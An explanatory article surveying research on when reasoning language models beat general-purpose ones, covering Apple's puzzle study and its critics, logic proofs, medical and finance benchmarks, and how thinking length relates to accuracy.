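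The other cause is that models often fail to state the rule. On MiniSCAN, one of the translation datasets, general-purpose models both stated the right rule and applied it in only 5.32% of cases, but their chain-of-thought answers were right 16.65% of the time. They had apparently learned part of the pattern without being able to state it, and writing out a wrong rule interfered with using it.

Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used their experiments to look for tasks where reasoning should hurt models. Its most striking result came from 100 artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules that generate strings of letters. For each problem, a model saw 15 strings from one grammar and judged whether a new string belonged to it. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one letter changed, so guessing would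 score 50%.

On 440 of these problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, while o1-preview, which reasoned first, scored 57.7%. These are different models, so a better comparison is GPT-4o with and without a step-by-step prompt. On the full set of 4,400 problems, the prompt cut its accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did slightly better with a chain of thought.

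Reasoning also hurt performance on two other tasks. All six vision models in the face-recognition test did worse when they described the faces first. In a task with exceptions to a general rule, models that reasoned needed up to 331% more rounds to learn the right labels. Three other tasks that people do worse on when they think aloud showed no consistent harm to models, and some models improved. Harm to people from thinking aloud is therefore a useful warning sign for models, but a poor predictor on its own. These experiments used models from 2024, so the same gaps may not persist today.

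### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test of where reasoning stops helping came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise one notch at a time without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
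| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for *n* = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a target order | Depends on the arrangement |

The main comparisons matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking against the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator played through each solution and rejected any that contained an illegal move.

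On the easiest puzzles, the general-purpose versions matched or beat the reasoning versions while using far fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning versions were more accurate. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero. The reasoning versions' accuracy fell to zero at a higher difficulty, but near that point they also began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might be running into fundamental barriers.

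Two further experiments seemed to support this. When the prompt included the complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models only had to follow it, but they failed at about the same number of disks as without it. On the MATH-500 problems, a general-purpose model did about as well as its reasoning counterpart when it could use the same number of tokens on many separate attempts. This second comparison favors the general-purpose model, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, while a user would still have to work out which attempt that was.

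### What the critics found

The collapse to zero drew quick criticism. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing of his comment.

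Lawsen also argued that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were long, not because the reasoning was hard. One model had stopped partway through its list of moves and written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right and took under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a correct program may show only that a model remembers it.

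The token limit does not explain why the models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and a limit of 64,000 tokens would not bind until 12 or 13 disks. A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves, long before the model reached the limit.

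Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed on Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On River Crossing, however, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable puzzles and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. These results come from one model and ten trials per puzzle.

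A better explanation for the Hanoi collapse is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, noted that if a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *m* moves right is

$$P(\text{all correct})=p^{m}$$

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles in Apple's tests. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, that would imply an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The same accuracy would give these success rates:

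| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A steady error rate of less than one move in a hundred thus produces what looks like a sudden collapse. It would also explain why asking for a few moves at a time didn't help, since the total number of moves stayed the same. But it doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which is unlikely under a steady error rate. R1 still collapsed at eight disks under greedy decoding, so random sampling was not the main source of its errors.

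Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer objected instead that the test barred models from writing and running a program, which any sensible solver would do. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed on River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With access to Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, solved them. They differed only on a much larger puzzle with 20 pairs. Both began with a faulty plan, but GPT-4o ran a program based on it and presented the wrong result, while o4-mini simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to one that worked. This is only one case, but it suggests that tools don't make reasoning redundant.

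The Apple team replied that it wanted to measure reasoning, and that letting the models run standard programs would have defeated the purpose. It accepted that some of the puzzles were impossible and dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs. It also noted that the models it tested had mostly failed from three pairs onward. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and the same two-person boat, so not all models fail at that point.

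Apple's findings on easy and medium puzzles hold up against these criticisms, since neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles explain them. Khan and colleagues are right that the paper lacks confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage on medium puzzles is uncertain. Models from 2025 did fail at Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks when they had to write out every move. The evidence shows that those models made occasional mistakes in long procedures when working without tools, which is a good reason to give a model tools. It doesn't support the larger claim of a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

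### Long proofs and a direct answer

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) ran a cleaner test of the same weakness. They built a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with words such as "and," "or" and "implies." Each statement came with a proof that it was true or false. They then trained two versions of each of several existing Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. One learned to write the proof before answering "true" or "false," and the other learned to answer immediately. Both versions saw the same statements, so the comparison isolates the effect of written reasoning better than comparing most pairs of commercial models would.

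Tong and colleagues trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs. They varied the tasks' *breadth*, the number of different statements of a given size, and *depth*, the number of steps needed to settle a statement. The title compares broad, shallow tasks to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a long, thin loaf.

The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad tasks, especially the larger models, but the direct models did better on the narrow ones. The widest gap, up to 50 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, was on the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. The principle is simple, but its proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

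The models with proofs made fewer outright errors when they reached an answer. On the deep tasks, however, many never finished, like Qwen3-8B under a tight token limit on GSM8K. Checking the proofs in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, also showed that some correct final answers lacked a valid proof.

To study the cause, Tong and colleagues used a much simpler task in which symbols form several separate chains and a small network must decide whether one symbol leads to another. When the network answered directly, its accuracy on unfamiliar distances fell with the square of the number of chains. When it listed the chain first, its accuracy stayed the same as chains were added. Longer chains favored the direct network. Doubling a network's width let the direct version learn chains twice as long, but the reasoning version only about 1.4 times as long. The Kempner Institute's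 *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes this to long reasoning diluting the information needed for the answer.

The results don't carry over directly to commercial reasoning models, because Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed proofs instead of using reinforcement learning. The answers were also only "true" or "false," which makes a direct answer easier than on an open question.

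### Everyday logic in 2026

General365, a benchmark from 2026, covers the opposite kind of task, with great variety and no specialist knowledge. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *GENERAL365*, wrote 365 original problems and 1,095 variants that need nothing beyond school knowledge. One asks for the possible ages of a stranger in a line of five, given clues about clothes, shoes and home regions. Two model families in the test have versions with and without reasoning:

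| Type of problem | DeepSeek-V3.2, Chat → Thinking | Qwen3-Max, Instruct → Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 37.6 → 54.9 | 48.5 → 57.2 |
| Space and time | 26.1 → 45.1 | 33.2 → 51.4 |
| Hidden information | 29.6 → 52.3 | 48.1 → 60.0 |
| Finding the best strategy | 22.5 → 48.3 | 40.8 → 48.3 |
| Misleading rules or wording | 37.1 → 49.2 | 47.7 → 46.2 |

Reasoning therefore improves accuracy well outside math, by 17 points overall for one family and 9 for the other. The advantage is much less reliable on problems with counterintuitive rules or misleading details. DeepSeek's reasoning version still scored 12 points higher than its general-purpose one on these problems, but Qwen's scored slightly lower.

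The researchers removed problems that the leading models solved easily, so these gaps apply to hard questions and are weak evidence about ordinary ones. They also ran every reasoning model at its highest setting. Several of the best averaged 25,000 to 30,000 output tokens per problem, which would cost at least $1.25 per problem at GPT-6 Astra's price.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 26 models, at 62.8%, with about half as many tokens. That score is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the test predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking still shows how much the choice of model matters. Qwen3-Max-Instruct scored 48.5% without a thinking phase, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.6% with one.

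## Do reasoning models do better in medicine, finance and engineering?

Reasoning models usually do better in medicine and engineering, but by less than the best-known figures suggest. In stock picking, a carefully controlled experiment found no reliable gain. Researchers in these fields often compare a new reasoning model with an older general-purpose one, so the gaps they report include a year or two of general progress. Researchers who changed only the reasoning setting found smaller gains, and sometimes losses.

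### An orthopaedic exam

Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, gave several models 702 text-only multiple-choice questions from Orthobullets, a study website for orthopaedic surgeons. GPT-4 got 69.7% right and OpenAI's o3 got 93.6%. Wrong answers fell from about 30 in every 100 to about 6, a cut of 79%. (The paper calls this a 34% error reduction, but 34% is the relative rise in accuracy.)

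That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and o3 from April 2025, and the two differ in many other ways. The study does contain one matched pair, Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. Diniz and colleagues count both modes as reasoning models, and every reasoning model beat GPT-4 by more than 14 points, while none beat o3. Opus 4 therefore scored between about 84% and 94% in both modes, so extended thinking changed its accuracy by at most about 10 points.

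A second measure suggests a small improvement. After each answer, Diniz and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, from 0 to 1, and calculated the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. On 400 of the questions, Opus 4 scored 0.094 with thinking and 0.115 without. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

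The effect of thinking on response time and price is clearer, although the paper's table of times and prices seems to have some labels swapped. It lists a median of 15.9 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4, but the abstract gives that time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also lists Opus 4 at $3.65 per 1,000 questions without thinking and $29.90 with it, although the token counts are fairly close, at 242 and 334. At Opus 4's list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, the row labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro best fits the non-thinking mode. If that row is Opus 4 without thinking, then thinking raised its median response time from 3.7 to 10.0 seconds, its median output from 4 to 334 tokens, and its cost per 1,000 questions from $6.18 to $29.90.

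Even this pair isn't perfectly matched. Extended thinking required a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of each token more random, while the other mode ran at 0. Diniz and colleagues also capped thinking at 1,024 tokens, so the test is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

### Little room left on medical exams

Two other medical studies compared the accuracy of different settings within one product. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking the same 193 questions three times each. The questions came from a sample paper for a British exam that doctors take to specialize in internal medicine. Instant got 94.8% of its answers right and Thinking got 97.2%. This is close to a matched comparison, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the settings behind the two modes.

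When a question counted as right if at least two of its three answers were right, the modes differed on only seven questions, and Thinking got six of them right. That difference isn't statistically significant. An analysis of all 1,158 individual answers did favor Thinking, whose odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times Instant's. Instant's mistakes came mostly from misreading the question or favoring a familiar diagnosis, while a larger share of Thinking's came from faulty logic.

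The pattern was similar in eye medicine. Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, ran three sizes of GPT-5 on 260 questions from behind a paywall, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
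| GPT-5 mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

The full-size model answered about four more of the 260 questions correctly at high effort than at low effort. The smallest model gained about 15, but at high effort it still scored 12 points below the full-size model at low effort. On this exam, using a better model helped far more than longer thinking. Antaki and colleagues dropped the "minimal" setting after all three models did worst with it in a 26-question trial, so the table leaves out the comparison in which reasoning would probably have made the most difference.

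### Kidney medicine and ultrasound reports

The medical studies with large gaps are mostly unmatched. Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, used 209 questions that Japanese kidney specialists answer to renew their certification. They compared two models from each of two companies:

| Type of question | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
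|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 209 | 69.9% | 87.6% | 62.7% | 83.7% |
| Recalling a fact (108) | 73.1% | 88.9% | 62.0% | 86.1% |
| Interpreting information (56) | 66.1% | 82.1% | 60.7% | 76.8% |
| Solving a problem (45) | 66.7% | 91.1% | 66.7% | 86.7% |

In each pair, the reasoning model is also newer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to a larger class of model than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results by question type suggest that these differences matter. Extra reasoning adds little to fact lookup in controlled tests, yet the Gemini gap was 24 points on recall and 20 on problem-solving. Much of that gap probably comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's greater medical knowledge. The OpenAI gap looks more like an effect of reasoning, at 16 points on recall and 24 on problem-solving, but the problem-solving figure rests on only 45 questions.

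*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, another unmatched comparison, found that reasoning models' advantage varied with the subject. They scored 83.4% on questions about therapy, and general-purpose models scored 75.8%. Therapy was the only broad category with a statistically significant gap, but the gaps on some individual topics were wider. Reasoning models scored 90.0% against 69.8% on disorders of the biliary tract and 85.7% against 70.5% on inflammatory bowel disease.

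Exam questions are tidier than hospital paperwork. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, collected 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals and turned them into seven tasks. In three of them, the model looked for mistakes in a report. In two, it assigned a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast lesion looks, from the written findings. In the last two, it judged how well a treatment had worked or recommended follow-up, and three senior physicians rated its answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the averages for 18 reasoning models and 6 general-purpose ones, all with downloadable weights, and for six physicians who did 30 cases per task:

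| Task | General-purpose | Reasoning | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding basic errors | 32.1% | 43.5% | 66.7% |
| Finding nonstandard terms | 21.5% | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| Finding conflicts between findings and conclusion | 56.1% | 59.4% | 88.2% |
| BI-RADS category, one type of scan | 31.6% | 44.4% | 85.6% |
| BI-RADS category, several types of scan | 51.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Judging response to treatment | 2.41 | 3.41 | 2.08 |
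| Recommending follow-up | 4.41 | 4.27 | 1.68 |

The reasoning models led on six of the seven tasks, but they scored below 60% on four of the five tasks with a right answer, and well below the physicians on most of those. At 65%, the best result, a model would put about one patient in three in the wrong category. The models outscored the physicians on the two written tasks, perhaps partly because the rating scheme rewarded detailed explanation.

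This comparison isn't matched either. The 24 models' average score across all seven tasks (on a 0–1 scale) rose from 0.448 for models released up to July 2025 to 0.587 for those from April 2026. If the reasoning models were newer on average, part of their lead comes from that. Neither this study nor the kidney study compared response times.

### Picking stocks

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, ran a much better controlled test, in which only the amount of reasoning changed. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model received information about 100 heavily traded US stocks. It scored each stock from −1 to +1 for its predicted performance relative to the others over the next five trading days. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest, held both for five days and paid a 0.1% fee on every trade.

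The information came in three forms: 64 numbers per stock about past prices and trading volume, recent news articles, and the same articles without company names or dates, which makes it harder for a model to recall what happened to the stock. DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ran with reasoning at "none" and "low," and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at "minimal" and "low." DeepSeek also ran at two higher settings. The experiment produced 808,800 predictions.

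The table shows how much low reasoning changed the daily return after fees, in hundredths of a percentage point, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Price data | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to +19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to +9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to +9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to +9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to +4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to +4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to +7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to +7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to +6.2) |

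All nine intervals include zero, so none of the tests shows a reliable gain. But this doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because stock prices are noisy. DeepSeek's +6.2 hundredths of a percentage point per day adds up to about 15% over a year of 252 trading days, and its interval runs from an 18% loss to a 49% gain. Chen and Wang calculate that the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was between 6.2 and 19.2 hundredths of a point per day, depending on the test. It would probably have missed a real gain of 5% a year.

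The amount of reasoning also differed widely between models. Dividing Chen and Wang's token totals by the number of requests that allowed reasoning gives about 22,000 thinking tokens per request for DeepSeek and only about 90 for GPT-5.6 Luna, to score 25 stocks. The Luna result is therefore almost no evidence about long reasoning. The DeepSeek result is more informative, and its returns didn't improve steadily with more thinking. On price data, its average returns fell at each step from no reasoning to the maximum.

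In one test, reasoning seems to have hurt DeepSeek's trading. Chen and Wang repeated the requests for 48 of the dates, giving three runs per setting. When the news had names removed, DeepSeek's average daily return on those dates was 0.090 percentage points lower with low reasoning than with none, and it was lower in all three runs. Over the full year, however, low reasoning did slightly better than none. Because the three runs covered the same days in the same market, they show that the lower return on those dates wasn't due to random variation in the model's answers, but not that it would happen on other dates.

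Most of these portfolios were bad investments at any setting. Of the 18 portfolios at the two lower settings, 13 lost money after fees, and the best earned 2.16% a year. Reasoning sometimes helped a model follow the required answer format. Gemini's unusable answers to the news task fell from 54 to 14 out of 964, but its returns didn't improve. Chen and Wang left response time out of their comparison because it depends on the provider.

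Agents that design their own trading strategies haven't shown a steady gain from reasoning either. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), six of nine models scored best at a reasoning setting below their highest. Claude Opus scored 44.28 at medium effort and 41.39 at max, and Kimi scored 38.31 at low and 31.86 at max. But GPT-6 Astra rose from 43.70 to 51.29 above high effort, when it added a rule that kept its money in cash on most days. With 38 runs across all the models and settings, a single design choice like this can change which setting looks best.

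### Simulating machines

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on turning written descriptions of machines into working simulations. One description is of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, and gives the mass, radius and starting position of each ball. The model first picks the parts it needs from a list, then receives the documentation for those parts and writes a program. Software runs the program and compares the result with an expert's version.

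Five models did 1,000 such tasks with thinking off and again with it on. (OpenAI's gpt-oss can't switch reasoning off, so it ran at low and medium.) All five ran on the researchers' own computers:

| Model | Success | Tokens per task | Minutes for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.0% → 75.0% | 622 → 6,245 | 33 → 335 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% → 86.0% | 521 → 3,267 | 109 → 670 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 67.6% → 76.0% | 750 → 2,609 | 18 → 59 |
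| Qwen3.5 27B | 81.1% → 76.7% | 454 → 9,659 | 167 → 2,979 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82.1% → 77.9% | 664 → 7,213 | 235 → 2,400 |

With thinking turned on, three models gained 5 to 9 points and the two Qwen models lost about 4. Running times were 3 to 18 times as long. The Qwen models worked through the tasks one at a time, so their running time per task is how long a user would wait. Qwen3.5 took an average of about 10 seconds per task without thinking and 3 minutes with it.

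Apart from thinking, the two conditions differed only in temperature, which was zero without thinking and each model's default with it. Across the five models, thinking reduced errors in mass and inertia from an average of 40.6 to 9.6 per model, and errors in the position and movement of parts from 41.6 to 13.2.

The length limit is a likely reason the Qwen models got worse. With thinking on, the settings imply a cap of 7,680 tokens per response, and Qwen3.5 used an average of 9,659 tokens across the two responses that each task needs. Some of its programs may have been cut off before they were complete, as happened to Qwen3-8B on school math problems under a tight limit. Gerstmayr and colleagues watched for this and reran tests when the limit had a significant effect, so the cause isn't certain.

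### What the tasks with a gain have in common

Each mechanics task and exam question has one answer that a program or an answer key can check. Developers also use problems of this kind to train models to reason. In trading, nobody can check the answer until prices have moved.

The mechanics tasks also put everything the model needs in the prompt, including the documentation. A model can rarely fill in a missing fact by thinking longer. In the kidney study, all four models got 15 questions wrong, and many of these depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. One was about risk factors in Japan's 2019 guidelines on high blood pressure. The models counted obesity as a major factor, following international standards, but the Japanese guidelines don't. Predicting stock prices is an extreme case, since much of what will move them over the next five days hasn't happened yet.

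Whether reasoning models do better may depend more on having the relevant information than on the task having a single right answer. In the ultrasound study, one of their largest gains came in judging the response to treatment, a task with no answer key but in which the model sees reports from before and after treatment. The model also sees both reports when recommending follow-up, where there was no gain, but both groups of models already averaged above 4 out of 5 on that task. These unmatched comparisons only hint at an explanation.

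In radiology, reasoning models may have a larger advantage on teaching cases than on real ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* includes both kinds. With the key images provided, o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and GPT-4o scored 0.81, but on the clinical cases they scored 0.79 and 0.77. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking beat the older Gemini 2 Flash on the teaching cases, 0.93 to 0.82, but scored lower on the clinical ones, 0.79 to 0.82. Both reasoning models were newer than the models they were compared with, which should have helped them on either set. Teaching cases are usually chosen because they contain the clues that lead to the diagnosis, which a real patient's file may lack.

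## Does thinking longer make the same model more accurate?

Thinking longer makes a model more accurate until it has enough room to reason. After that, more room usually adds little and sometimes lowers the score. Studies seem to disagree about this partly because they measure different things. Some compare a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, and the longer answers are usually less accurate. Others change how long the model thinks and check whether its score changes. Only the second kind can show that length itself makes a difference.

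### Why long answers look bad

Models write more on hard questions, and they also get more of them wrong. Long answers therefore fail more often than short ones even if length does no harm. The invented numbers below show how far this can go. A made-up model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
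| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

Long answers are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 27 points less accurate overall because most of them are answers to hard questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the bottom row might tell the model to think less, which would probably lower its score.

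Models write more as questions get harder. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for nearly every model. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles that ranged from trivial to hard for people. Over that range, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, while the models' average output grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000.

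### Long answers in real tests

The Microsoft Research study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) tested nine models on eight kinds of problem, from olympiad math to scheduling meetings. As problems got harder, the reasoning models wrote more and got fewer right. On the meeting task, token use kept rising with difficulty and accuracy held up fairly well, so the extra text was probably useful. On the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, token use leveled off at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy fell much faster.

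Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence of whether thinking longer improves accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tried to control for difficulty. They gave o1-mini and o3-mini 4,428 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, which labels each problem by field and difficulty. Longer answers failed more often even within a single difficulty tier. With field and tier held constant, every extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in the chance of a right answer of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

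Raising o3-mini from medium to high effort increased its accuracy by about 4 points, even though longer answers were less accurate within each setting. Those figures therefore don't show that o3-mini should think less. High effort also more than doubled the number of reasoning tokens, including on problems the model could already solve at medium.

Ballon and colleagues suggest that long answers may fail because models write more on problems they can't solve, or because a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. High effort made o3-mini more accurate, which favors the first explanation, at least for that model. The four difficulty tiers are also coarse, so the longer answers within a tier probably still come from its harder problems.

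### Several attempts at the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares several attempts at the same math or science question for ten reasoning models, which holds difficulty fixed. Shorter chains of thought were still more accurate, and the link between length and accuracy was stronger on harder questions.

Even this doesn't show that thinking longer causes wrong answers. When an attempt hits a dead end, it runs long while the model looks for another approach. In that case the dead end causes the extra length, and stopping the model earlier wouldn't have given it the right answer.

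A long reasoning chain can still be a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. On exam questions about mouth and jaw surgery, o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong, according to *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, took 0.2 seconds either way.

Long answers are a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to MATH-500 by length into ten equal groups. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups but only 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84.4% of the time in its longest group, a few points below its best.

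The effect of thinking longer also depends on how hard the question is. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on easy questions stayed high at almost any length, and on the hardest it stayed low. Length mattered mainly on questions the model could solve only some of the time, where accuracy peaked when the chain of thought was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter.

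### Adding and cutting thinking time

The simplest way to make a model think longer is to raise its effort setting or token budget, which can improve its results a great deal. In the *Sanzaru* teamwork benchmark, removing a 4,096-token cap nearly doubled one model's success rate.

On factual questions, more thinking helps much less. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), higher effort made o4-mini write more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over 6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but raising it to 2,048 added nothing. At the smallest budgets the models often couldn't finish their reasoning, so the gain came from letting them finish.

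In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended thinking far beyond its normal length. They used three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning the models had learned to reason by imitating it. They shortened the thinking by capping the number of tokens, and lengthened it by blocking the marker that ends it and inserting the word "Wait" so that the model had to continue.

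The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 82.2% on the GSM8K school math problems with an average of 385 thinking tokens. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the two larger models and on two harder math tests.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this shape with a simplified picture in which every possible answer is a point on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance $v$. The reward is another bell curve, centered on the best answer, with variance $w$. If the two centers are a distance $d$ apart, the average reward is

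$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2(v+w))}}{\sqrt{2\pi(v+w)}}$$

Extra thinking scatters the answers more widely, which raises $v$. If the model's typical answer is wrong, some of the scattered answers land near the right one, and the average reward goes up. With too much scatter, few answers land anywhere useful. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where

$$v+w=d^2$$

The further a model's typical answer is from the correct one, the more scatter in its answers helps. If the typical answer is already right, scatter can only make the model less accurate.

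The smallest model's answers became more varied as Ghosal and colleagues added more "Waits," and the variety rose steeply once accuracy had begun to fall. The formula is only an analogy, since a nearly correct answer to a math problem still counts as wrong. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain in accuracy an illusion, because more varied answers could produce it without better reasoning. But their accuracy figures can't show whether variety or better reasoning caused the gain, and the model did get more questions right.

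Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is also an artificial test. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" sometimes raised scores, sometimes lowered them and sometimes did nothing. The models mostly repeated their earlier answers, and on some problems they switched back and forth between answers. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), making "wait," "hmm" and similar words less likely cut about 1,000 tokens per answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output on MATH-500, with almost no loss of accuracy.

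A model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning has practiced deciding when to stop, but its training didn't cover receiving a "Wait" after it has finished. The fall to 70.3% is therefore good evidence against forcing a small model to continue, but weaker evidence against choosing a higher effort setting on a large one.

A model can also use the same tokens for several shorter chains of reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues had a model solve each problem several times independently and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens in total, this was up to 22% more accurate than one long chain. Balachandran and colleagues found that the better method depends on the task. On the AIME, GPT-4o gained more from separate attempts, but on easy traveling salesman problems it gained more from revising its work after feedback. The feedback came from a critic with access to the right answer, which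 a user wouldn't have.

### Tasks where more thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In controlled tests, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, or changed the effort setting. In natural tests, they asked each question five times without a budget and ranked the answers by length. The natural tests are therefore another comparison of several attempts at the same question, and only the controlled tests show what happens when a model has to think longer.

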